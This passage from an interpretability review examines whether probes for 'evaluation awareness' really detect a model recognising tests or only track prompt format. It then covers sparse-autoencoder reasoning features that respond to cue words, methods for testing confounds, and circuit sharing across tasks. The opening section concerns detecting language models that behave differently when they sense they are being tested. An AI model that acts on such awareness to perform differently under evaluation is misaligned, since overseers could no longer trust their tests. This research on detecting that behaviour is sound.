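Matching the training prompts addresses Devbunova's objection to how earlier probes were trained. Both prompts in a pair have the same layout, so a multiple-choice layout can't distinguish the two sides of the training data. But the test prompts are not matched, and Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts differ in topic, style and length. They argue that a direction built from matched pairs is unlikely to depend on such differences. It still could, because the phrase "AI evaluator" may itself activate features associated with the style or layout of tests. The direction would then include those features even though neither training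 prompt looked like a test, and it could separate MASK from WildChat by style alone. Many MASK prompts also assign the model a role and tell it what to conceal, whereas the WildChat sample excluded conversations with system messages, which often contain such instructions.

When matched prompts differ only in wording, the result also depends on the wording chosen. In Noël's experiment, 27 per cent of the variance in the directions was common to all the introductions. Another 40 per cent was specific to the evaluation introduction and 32 per cent to the deployment one. Sixteen pairs with similar framing can't show which of these parts is responsible for the AUROC.

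As a control, Heidari and colleagues scored the same prompts with random directions, which gave an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer. This makes it unlikely that any direction would separate the prompts, but it doesn't show what their direction represents. The comparison also slightly favors their direction, because its AUROC of 0.7 is the best result from dozens of layers. A random direction's best layer would also score above 0.5 by chance, though not necessarily as high as 0.7.

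Results from Nemotron-49B are a more direct reason to doubt that the score reflects a representation of being tested, since such a representation should point the same way for every test. When the score was averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated the MASK prompts in the opposite direction from two other benchmarks, one of maths problems and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC on MASK was about 0.3.

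The 16 pairs make it unlikely that the direction was learned from differences in format, but format could still be why it separates the test prompts. Applying the direction to Devbunova's four sets would be a better test. If the rewritten requests scored about the same as the casual ones, format would be a much less plausible explanation.

In longer interactions, signs of testing can come from the task or from the environment, such as unrealistic replies from users or software tools. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected records of a government institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant. These real tasks help researchers distinguish the two sources.

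### Reasoning features that respond to words

Written-out reasoning often contains words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds to one of them will be more active on reasoning than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features selected for being more active on reasoning respond to anything beyond such words. They studied six models from the Gemma and Llama families, including a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they compared every feature's highest activation on short extracts of reasoning with its highest activation on general web text, and kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference (Cohen's d).

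In the token-insertion test, Ma and colleagues took three of the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted them into text without reasoning. In other versions, they inserted short phrases or added the words that usually came before the tokens. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became more active, depending on the combination, although a feature that tracked reasoning should hardly have responded to a few added words.

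That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Each feature was also categorised by its strongest response to any version of the test, so it had several chances to fail. With a stricter threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the share was between 23 and 66 per cent in the three main models. Typical words were therefore enough to produce a large response in many, but not all, of the supposed reasoning features.

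Ma and colleagues next examined up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination for the three main models, 248 in all. Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, proposed what each feature responded to and then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on reasoning;
- paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but lowered the activation to less than 5 per cent of that maximum.

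Gemini had up to ten rounds to find them. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", or to formal openings such as "We are given".

The finding of zero reasoning features out of 248 partly reflects a demanding standard. A feature that tracked reasoning in most ordinary text could still fail because of a few counterexamples written to defeat it, and the same language model wrote the counterexamples and made the final decision. The activations also came from existing texts, so the tests don't show what the features do while a model works on a problem. But if paraphrases preserve the reasoning and nearly eliminate a feature's activation, that is strong evidence against calling it a reasoning feature,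 however large the original contrast was.

### Why sparsity favours cues

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder may learn a feature for "wait" more easily than one for reasoning. In their simplified model, the activation vector for a piece of reasoning is

h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction of a cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g, with strength b, represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It spreads evenly over n other directions and has an average squared length of 1.

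The autoencoder has to reconstruct h from feature activations z while keeping their total size small. It minimises

|h − Wz|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where W contains the features' directions and λ sets the penalty for activity. If the directions are perpendicular and match those of the cue and the varying part, the best solution moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2. Any coordinate smaller than λ/2 becomes exactly zero.

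Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4. The cue and the varying part start with the same average squared size, and the autoencoder shrinks each coordinate by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64 per cent of its squared size. If the varying part has only four directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.5, and it keeps about half of its squared size. If it has 100 directions, its coordinates are typically about 0.1, so most become zero and it keeps only about 1 per cent.

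Ma and colleagues show that the surviving share falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. They also prove that autoencoders with a fixed number of active features can recover only a small share of the varying part if that number is small compared with n.

This explanation holds only if reasoning has no other stable direction. If an operation such as checking an earlier step recurred in the same form across many problems, it could have its own direction, and the autoencoder could keep it despite the penalty, as it keeps the cue. The calculation also describes only what the autoencoder discards. The varying part is still in the model's residual stream, where later layers can read it, so the model may still represent reasoning internally even if the autoencoder has no single feature for it.

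### When the cue is part of the task

Controlling for every correlated cue can go too far, because a model may use some of those cues to recognise the task. Ma and colleagues similarly point out that some recurring words may be a genuine part of reasoning, since a model has to express its reasoning in words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes how too little balancing leaves misleading correlations in a language dataset, while too much discards meaningful information.

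Brain researchers have debated this question about the parahippocampal place area, a region that responds strongly to scenes. Rajimehr, Devaney and colleagues (2011), in *The “Parahippocampal Place Area” Responds Preferentially to High Spatial Frequencies*, argued that it responds to edges, a simpler property of images. *Rectilinear Edge Selectivity Is Insufficient to Explain the Category Selectivity* points out that a region for scenes might respond more to such simple features because people are more likely to interpret images that have them as scenes. Removing the features would then also remove much of what makes an image look like a scene.

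Benchmark format may play a similar role in evaluation awareness. A question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test, so a model that recognises tests could misclassify a user's request in that layout as one. The standard probe's 94.5 per cent might then accurately reflect the model's own mistake. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit this explanation, since the model also misclassified almost all the rewritten requests when Nayan and colleagues tested it directly. They also fit the simpler explanation that both the probe and the model's answers depend on format, without any representation of testing.

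Testing each task with and without the cue can often separate a response to the cue from a response to the task. In the train example, "how long" naturally cues a question about duration, but it can also be used to ask for a word count. The invented activations below are for the train sentence when it follows each instruction.

| Instruction | Follows the phrase | Follows the task | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
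| How long did the journey take? | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Work out the train's travel time. | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| How long is this in words? | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Count the words in this sentence. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment with only the first and last instructions could not distinguish the three components. The other two instructions separate the phrase from the task. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (He, Hung and Cheung, 2020) applied the same idea to the brain. Participants saw images of round and elongated animals and tools, with either fine or coarse detail, so neither shape nor level of detail could identify the category.

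The component that needs both is harder to interpret. It could respond to "how long" only when the phrase refers to duration, or it could be one of several components that help the model recognise the journey task from different wordings. If the model still answers "ninety-five minutes" when asked to work out the travel time, it can do the task without this component being active. If the model fails, the component may be inactive because the model didn't recognise the task, so its inactivity doesn't show that it only detects a phrase.

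Some combinations of cue and task are also impossible to write. A researcher can remove "wait" from a piece of reasoning, but not every word that connects one step to the next. Evaluation awareness can't be separated from its cues at all, because a model can respond only to signs of testing. If a control removes every sign by copying a real user's request word for word, the two prompts are identical and so are all the activations.

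In that case, varying the signs is more useful than removing them all. A component that responds only to lettered options is probably a format detector. For one that also responds to a casual message announcing a test, and to an implausible scenario with no options, "being tested" is a better description. If that description is right, the component should be less active when a user says they want a quiz for a party, even though the quiz has lettered options.

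### An order for testing confounds

Suppose a component is more active on the train sentence after the journey question than after the word-count question. The prompts below test for the usual confounds, starting with the easiest to check.

| Order | Confound | Prompt to add | Result that points to the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length and position | The word-count question, reworded to have as many tokens as the journey question | The difference shrinks |
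| 2 | Instruction words | "Work out the train's travel time." and "How long is this in words?" | The activity follows "how long" |
| 3 | Format and genre | The word-count question in the exact layout and style of the journey prompt | The difference shrinks |
| 4 | Topic | "How long did the soup take?" before "The soup went on at 9:40 and came off at 11:15." | The activity drops although the model still has to work out a duration |
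| 5 | Coming answer | "What is half of 190 minutes?" before the train sentence | The activity is as high as in the journey task |
| 6 | Difficulty | The journey question with times of 9:00 and 10:00, and "How many letters does this contain?" before the original sentence | The activity is lower for the easy journey than for the letter count |

Length is the first difference to test because researchers can check it by counting tokens, and every later prompt should match in length too. The instruction's words come next because setting a different task nearly always changes them. Using the same layout and sentences in both conditions removes most of the risk from format and topic. The coming answer and difficulty come last because testing them requires checking what the model answers and how much probability it gives that answer. At the last token of the prompt, though, the coming answer should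 be the second test, since components that prepare the output are likely to be active there.

A confound may explain only part of a difference. If the activation differs by 4 between the original questions and by 1.5 after rewording, the wording may account for 2.5, provided the change is larger than the variation between other paraphrases. The researcher should keep the new wording for the remaining tests, so that they apply to the unexplained 1.5.

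## When do near-identical activations show that a component analyses its input whatever the task?

Tests for confounds help explain why activations differ between two conditions, but often the activations hardly differ. Suppose the clock-time feature is about as active on the train sentence under the word-count question as under the journey question. Concluding that the feature is a general-purpose input analyser requires five premises, each of which can fail while the others hold.

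| What has to be true | What near-identical activations could mean if it is false | A check for the clock-time feature |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction could have affected the component at the token measured | Nothing, because every component would have matched | Put the instruction first, and find another component at that token that does change |
| The control stopped the model from doing the original task | The researcher compared the task with itself | See whether the model still works out "ninety-five minutes" |
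| The activations are equivalent within a justified margin | There were too few prompts to detect a difference | Run an equivalence test |
| The activation varies with the input | The component is active on everything, or on nothing | Replace the clock times with "dawn" and "dusk" |
| The result holds over several unlike tasks | The component serves only tasks like the ones tested | Ask for a French translation, a spelling check and the name of the vehicle |

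Putting the instruction first lets it affect how the model processes the sentence, but the model may not have carried any information about the task to that token by the layer under study. The first check is therefore to look for another component that changes there. If one does, information about the task was available, and the stability of the clock-time feature is evidence that it analyses its input whatever the task. If none does, the researcher should try a later layer.

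How many tasks are enough? Suppose a researcher tries n further tasks and none of them changes the feature's response. If those tasks were a random sample of all the tasks of interest, the researcher could say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of tasks that would change the response is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This limit is 78 per cent with two tasks, 26 per cent with ten and still about 10 per cent with 30. Nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from, so in practice how different the tasks are matters more than how many there are. "How long did the journey take?" and "Which of the times is later?" both make the clock times relevant, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Agreement between one of these questions and a spelling check would add more.

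### Components that are active on everything

Only a test that varies the input can rule out a component that is always equally active. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that come close to this, as they are active on almost any prompt laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant. They feed a group of "can't answer" features, which therefore seem to be active by default. The model doesn't know the name Michael Batkin, and when the prompt asked which sport he plays, the "can't answer" features were active and the model apologised. When the prompt asked about Michael Jordan, each of these features was weaker or inactive.

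How these features would look in a matched control depends on the inputs. If a researcher used only unknown names and asked where each person was born or which sport they played, the "can't answer" features would probably be active throughout and seem to analyse nothing. Adding a known name, such as Michael Jordan, would show that they respond to whether the model knows the answer. It probably wouldn't show what the conversation-layout features respond to, since both prompts have that layout. For that, the researcher would need text that isn't a conversation.

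### Reasoning from activity back to the task

If a component is active under almost any task, its activity is poor evidence about which task the model is doing. The psychologist Russell Poldrack made this point about brain imaging in 2006. Researchers would see activity in a brain region and conclude that the person was engaged in the mental process they associated with that region. Psychologists call this reverse inference, and it is weaker the more often the region is active when the process is absent.

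Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds of the task after seeing activity = odds before × P(active | task) / P(active | control)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a component is active on 95 per cent of task prompts and 93 per cent of control prompts, the ratio is 0.95/0.93, or about 1.02. The first row of the table below shows how this ratio changes the estimate of a researcher who starts out thinking that the task and the control are equally likely. The other two components are invented for comparison.

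| Active on task prompts | Active on control prompts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the task, starting from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 30% | 1% | 30 | 97% |

The top-row component's activity provides almost no evidence. Even activity on 30 independent prompts from the same condition would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.9. The bottom-row component is inactive on most task prompts, but its activity is much stronger evidence. A label based on the passages where a component is active can't show this difference, because it leaves out how often the component is active elsewhere.

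The ratio also depends on the controls. If they contained no clock times, the clock-time feature might be active on only 5 per cent of them, and the ratio would be 19. That ratio would reflect the text in the prompts, not the task. A ratio near 1 is not enough to show that a component analyses its input, since a component that is always active has a ratio of exactly 1. The calculation also counts only whether a component is active, so it would miss a difference in strength, such as a typical activation of 8 under the task and 2 under the control.

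### When the model does the task without being asked

A null prompt removes the instruction, but the model may do the task anyway. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens in vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. The models attempted simulated tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, with either the correct instruction or an empty one. The scene gives clear cues about what to do in the "object" group of tasks, but leaves the task ambiguous in the "goal" group. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

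| Model | Object, correct instruction | Object, empty instruction | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 96 | 98 | 12 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93 | 70 | 97 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 100 | 60 | 94 | 10 |
| π0.5 | 91 | 32 | 93 | 6 |
| SmolVLA | 89 | 0 | not reported | not reported |

For OpenVLA-OFT on the object tasks, the empty instruction was hardly a control at all. Suppose a component has an average activation of A when a model does the task and B when it doesn't, and the model still does the task on a share u of the control runs. The average difference between the conditions is then

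(1 − u)(A − B)

If A − B is 4 and u is 0.96, the measured difference is only 0.16, so a component whose activity depends strongly on the task would look nearly unaffected by it. If u is 0.12, as it is for the same model on the goal tasks, the difference is 3.5. The success rate may understate u, because a robot can attempt the task and fail.

When the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 still completed the task in 97 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 87 per cent under the ordinary instruction in the same experiment.

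By contrast, SmolVLA failed all 500 runs of the object tasks when the instruction was empty. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 11 of 12 runs with the correct instruction, but in none when the instruction was empty, irrelevant or a one-word fragment. An empty prompt may therefore have disrupted the model in general. If so, a change in a component's activity would not show that the component was specific to the task.

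The empty instruction changed the models' activations even where it hardly changed their behaviour. In every model that takes instructions, a linear classifier trained on late-layer activations could identify the kind of prompt with over 99 per cent accuracy. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models represent the instruction but use it only when the scene doesn't determine the goal. However, the kinds of prompt contain different words, so the classifiers may have relied on wording, and their accuracy doesn't show that the models represented different tasks.

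A further experiment tested whether the activations affect behaviour. In a batch of 50 runs per group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded on 6 per cent of the goal tasks with an empty instruction. When the researchers replaced the activations in its vision-language part with ones recorded under the correct instruction, it succeeded on 80 per cent. The empty instruction had therefore removed something the model needed on these tasks. On a third group, which tests spatial relations, the same replacement raised success from 62 to 78 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

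A language model could also infer a task from the train sentence alone, and might continue with "The journey took ninety-five minutes". Researchers can check the output for this, but a model may work out the interval without writing it down. In Arora and colleagues' controls, for instance, the activity for pairs of months could stay arranged by interval when nothing in the prompt called for one. The word-count question is a better control than an empty prompt because a correct answer of "nine" shows that the model did the other task, though not that it did only that task.

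### Small changes in many components

Every component in a layer can pass an equivalence test while the layer as a whole clearly differs between tasks. Suppose 1,000 features each differ between the journey and word-count questions by 0.2 standard deviations, and their variation is independent and roughly normal. A researcher who used one feature to guess which question came first would be right 54 per cent of the time. Adding up all 1,000, each counted in the direction of its own shift, gives a total that differs by

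0.2 × √1,000 ≈ 6.3 standard deviations

The researcher would now be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Real features are correlated, and researchers have to estimate the direction of each shift from data, so the gain would usually be smaller.

There is evidence of such spreading in brains. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, who could still read the details of the task from the activity of a population of prefrontal neurons after leaving out the neurons that were individually selective for those details. In the robot models, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that several features carry the same concept.

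If the task's effect is spread across the layer, the layer isn't mainly an input analyser, though the clock-time feature could still be one because its own response barely changes between tasks. To check for a spread-out effect, a researcher can train a classifier on the whole layer to tell the two tasks apart and test it on instructions with new wording.

### The same activity, used under one task and ignored under another

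All five premises can be true of a component whose output matters for only one of the tasks. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied a similar possibility in two monkeys. The monkeys watched coloured dots moving on a screen for three-quarters of a second. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The strength of the motion and colour varied at random, so the same display could require opposite answers under the two cues.

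This is a matched control in which the display stays the same and only the question changes. The irrelevant property had only a weak effect on the monkeys' choices, which confirms that the cue worked.

Mante and his co-workers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in choosing eye movements. Single neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, cue and upcoming choice, so the researchers combined 388 recordings of single neurons with 1,014 recordings that each picked up several neurons. They then used regression to find a direction in the combined activity for each of the four variables.

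Irrelevant motion shifted the activity along the motion direction almost as much as relevant motion did. Mante and colleagues found that signals were somewhat weaker when irrelevant, but not by enough to explain the monkeys' behaviour. Relevant motion of medium strength influenced the monkeys' choices a great deal, but strong irrelevant motion hardly influenced them, even though it shifted the activity further. So the brain could not have been ignoring the irrelevant motion simply by filtering it out before it reached this area. Colour gave the same result in one monkey. In the other, the result was unclear because the activity for colour was hard to separate from the activity for the choice.

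To find out how the same signal could count under one cue and not the other, the researchers trained an artificial recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into one another, on a similar task. When its input stops, the network's activity settles somewhere along a line, and its position on the line records the evidence so far. A brief pulse of motion or colour pushes the activity off the line, and the network's own feedback brings it back, often to a different place. The change in position is

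s · u

where u is the push and s is what the study calls the selection vector. The push is the same under both cues, but s changes.

Invented numbers show how this works. Let the three coordinates be position on the line, motion and colour. A motion pulse is (0.5, 1, 0) and a colour pulse is (0.5, 0, 1), so both begin by moving the activity 0.5 along the line. Under the motion cue, let s be (1, 0.5, −0.5):

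- the motion pulse ends up moving the position by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1;
- the colour pulse ends up moving it by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Under the colour cue, s is (1, −0.5, 0.5) and the results reverse. A researcher who recorded only the two pulses would find them identical under both cues and could not tell which pulse the network was about to use.

### A challenge from the same recordings

Langdon and Engel (2025) reanalysed these recordings in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* and reached a different conclusion. They described the activity with a small circuit of eight nodes, two each for the cue, motion, colour and choice. The earlier regression treated these variables separately, whereas the circuit model also estimates how they influence one another. In the fitted circuit, each cue inhibited the property that was irrelevant to the task. Along the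 circuit's own motion and colour directions, irrelevant signals were significantly weaker in both monkeys.

When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the nodes of their model, it gave different directions, in which irrelevant signals were much less suppressed, as Mante and colleagues had found. So whether the irrelevant input looks the same under both cues depends on which direction in the activity a researcher measures. The full circuit model's directions explained only 11 per cent of the variance in the activity in one monkey and 7 per cent in the other, and those of the model without connections explained about 1 per cent in each.

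Langdon and Engel then used trained networks to test which directions of activity affect the choice. A decoder had found a direction that carried irrelevant motion at full strength, but pushing the activity along it hardly changed the networks' choices. An equal push along the circuit model's motion direction did change them. They couldn't run this test on the monkeys, but irrelevant signals were less suppressed when the monkeys answered wrongly, which fits the idea that suppression helped them answer correctly.

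The two accounts overlap, since Langdon and Engel also found a selection vector in their networks and regard it as another description of the inhibition. The remaining dispute is whether irrelevant information reaches the decision at nearly full strength or whether the strong signal lies in a direction that the decision doesn't use.

Other studies disagree on whether the prefrontal cortex represents information that is irrelevant to the task. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a different method and again found both relevant and irrelevant information. *The lateral prefrontal cortex of primates encodes stimulus colors* reports that one prefrontal area in macaques represents colour whether or not it matters for the task. By contrast, *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*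 found only the relevant stimulus in the medial prefrontal cortex. Experience with the task may partly explain the disagreement, since *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* found that prefrontal activity came to suppress irrelevant stimuli as animals learned.

Language models may also use the same activity in different ways. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for "4 + 5" push the model towards answering 9, as they would for a simple sum. But other features activate when the expression has a further step, and in that context the features for "4 + 5" also feed a computation that multiplies 9 by 3. Measuring only the features for "4 + 5" would not show whether 9 was the answer or an intermediate result.

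### Addition in sums, star tables and citations

The best-known candidate for a general-purpose component in a language model may be an addition feature from the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues measured how such features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which shows that the features vary with the input.

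They then looked at ordinary text where this feature was active, and often found a hidden sum:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.
- In a table of costs, each row was about 9,000 higher than the one before, and the last complete row was close to 27,000.
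- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to supply the year. The volume number added to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995.

The model uses the feature to calculate the year in the citation. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the arithmetic requires.

None of these texts contains an instruction to add. The model has to work out from the text that addition is needed and which numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does so. A researcher might use the citation as a null prompt because it doesn't ask for a sum. Since the model adds in both conditions, the researcher would find the feature active and might wrongly conclude that it responds to numbers whatever the task.

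The comparison is also the reverse of a matched control, because these examples keep the addition and change nearly everything else in the text. They are good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on plus signs, on a question or on the subject of the text. They can't show whether it depends on addition, because that would take a prompt with the same two numbers and a different operation, such as "calc: max(36,59)=" in place of "calc: 36+59=". The examples also come from text where the feature was already active, so they don't show how often it is inactive when a text requires adding 6 and 9.

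If the feature were inactive when the model only had to pick the larger number, it would count as general-purpose or task-specific depending on how narrowly the researcher defined the task.

| Task, as the researcher describes it | Comparison | Result, if the feature needs addition | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a written sum | The sum and the citation | Active in both | General-purpose |
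| Adding two numbers | The sum and the larger number | Active only in the sum | Task-specific |
| Predicting the next token | None, because every prompt involves it | No result | None |

The activations are the same in every row. The interaction h in the two-way decomposition is close to zero when all the tasks in the table require addition, and large when some of them don't. So "task" in the definition of a general-purpose analyser can only mean the tasks the researcher compared.

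Some descriptions still predict the feature's activity on new text better than others. "Written sums" would miss the citation, while "numbers" would wrongly include every page number ending in 6. "Adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9" covers all the examples found so far, and a researcher could test it on text the study didn't use, such as a bus timetable or a football score.

The clock-time feature, too, might be equally active when the model works out a journey time, counts words and translates into French, but inactive when the model is told to spell the sentence backwards. It would then be general only across tasks that involve reading the sentence as words. If a researcher listed the tasks tested instead of just calling the feature "general-purpose", others could see that nobody had yet tried spelling backwards.

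## How much do different tasks share components in language models?

The more often tasks share components, the less surprising it is for a component to have near-identical activations in a task and its control. If most components served many tasks, a researcher would need strong evidence to call one task-specific. Most of what is known about sharing comes from studies of circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers can compare two circuits by counting the components they share.

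### Two tasks in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) addresses a common criticism of circuit research, that if every task had its own circuit, explaining a model would require a separate explanation for each task. The paper compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the name that occurs only once. In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. The prompts look very different, but both tasks require the model to choose one word from several candidates and copy it.

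To find the circuits, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head with its output on a prompt that had a different answer, and let the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. If this lowered the model's preference for the correct answer, the head mattered for that part. They worked backwards from the answer and found three steps in each task:

- Some heads detect a repeated word, which is "Tom" in the name task and the object in question in the colour task.
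- In the name task, inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "Tom". In the colour task, content gatherer heads steer them towards the object's colour.
- Mover heads copy the word they attend to most.

Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) belonged to both. The name task also used three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which makes the word it attends to less likely. The colour task used three content gatherer heads instead.

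GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. The inhibition heads were also active in this task but spread their attention over all the colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. That rise is weak evidence of sharing, because the researchers had to know the right answer to point the heads at the wrong ones. Forcing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, just by making the wrong colours less likely. Changing the inhibition heads also made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the circuit for names predicts. This is better evidence, because it shows that the connection between the two groups of heads works in both tasks.

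The 78 per cent figure is probably not typical, since the researchers chose Colored Objects because its solution seemed similar to the name task's. They also traced circuits for two less similar tasks. In the first, the model completes a span of years with a later year, and 3 of the circuit's 18 components were shared with the name task and 4 with the colour task. In the second, the model names a country's capital, and 4 of the circuit's 16 components, all mover heads, appeared in both original circuits. The circuits for these two additional tasks included MLP layers, whereas the original comparison counted only attention heads.

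Overlap was also lower in larger versions of GPT-2. The two tasks shared five of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in GPT-2 Large, and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the top ten heads for names in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads in the colour task, although they ranked outside the top ten there. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, so a list of the most important heads can miss one that behaves the same way in both tasks.

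### Removing one task's circuit during another

Two tasks whose circuits contain the same component don't necessarily share a method, because the model may need that component for almost every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this possibility on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with two to four billion parameters each. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions.

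For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component by estimating the effect of patching it:

score = (activation on an altered prompt − activation on the original) × sensitivity

The altered prompt has a different correct answer. The sensitivity is how fast the log-probability of the original answer changes with the component's activation. Li and Subramani calculated it with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They kept the top 10 per cent of components on each prompt, and a task's circuit consists of the components kept on at least half of its prompts.

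They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's top components that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they removed circuits by setting their activations to zero and calculated a gap for each task A:

gap = (drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

They did this twice, first treating each attention head and each MLP block (all the neurons in one MLP layer) as a component, then treating each MLP neuron as one.

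| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own when the circuits were made of heads or blocks. It did much less damage when they were made of neurons, but neuron circuits covered only a small part of what mattered on any one prompt. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

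Even the neuron circuits were only relatively task-specific. In Gemma-2-2B, removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks by 26 to 31 per cent. Among the heads and blocks, the addition circuit was still somewhat specific. Removing the components it did not share with the other circuit in a pair reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, removing such unshared components did about as much damage to other tasks as to their own, or more.

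The circuits also changed more with the scoring method than with the task. For heads and blocks, the average Jaccard overlap between two tasks under EAP-IG was 0.56, while the overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task was only 0.23.

### Why blocks look shared and neurons look specific

One reason is that a model has very few MLP blocks. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 attention heads but only 28 blocks, and each block adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons, so a block will often affect the answer more than a single head does. Under EAP-IG, the addition circuit in this model contains all 28 blocks. Removing that circuit leaves a model with no MLP blocks, which could hardly do any of the six tasks. If removing either of two circuits destroys performance, the specificity gap will be close to zero whatever the individual components do.

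In the Gemma models, the top 24 components on a typical prompt included between 20 and 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 22/26, or 0.85. Much of the overlap in these models therefore follows from how many blocks the method selects.

The size of the unit matters even if two tasks have nothing in common. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, and its average neuron circuit contains 2,242 of them. If two tasks each used that many neurons at random, they would share about

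2,242 × 2,242 / 239,616 ≈ 21

neurons, for an overlap of 0.005. But each task would use about 86 neurons in every block, so a researcher who counted blocks would find all 26 in both circuits and report an overlap of 1. A shared block is therefore compatible with two tasks using almost entirely different neurons inside it.

Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks may perform general operations that every task needs, such as retrieving stored knowledge. They also point out that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so tasks that rely on different features will often share a block. The neuron results fit the second explanation better. If the blocks performed the same operations in every task, some neurons should be important in every task. But neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except between the two sets of science questions. General operations could still be spread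 over many neurons that each contribute too little to reach the top 10 per cent.

The low overlap between neuron circuits may also arise because the six tasks use different texts. Every addition prompt contains digits and most of the other prompts don't, so a neuron that responds to digits could look specific to addition.

The altered prompts also affect which components the circuits contain. For the three multiple-choice tasks, the altered prompt only reorders the answer options. Scores are therefore higher for components that help the model choose the right letter, and may be low for those that supply the scientific knowledge.

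Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, and the results resembled those for neurons. Average consistency was 17 per cent for features and 9 per cent for neurons, but at least 91 per cent on every task for heads and blocks. The specificity gap was 28 per cent of the original accuracy for features and 30 per cent for neurons.

The name task shows that a feature circuit can be misleading. Removing the 256 features in its circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. The researchers concluded that the features shared across prompts represent the sentence template, while those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A feature can therefore be active throughout one task and rarely in others because of the prompts' wording.

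### Seventeen components in all six circuits

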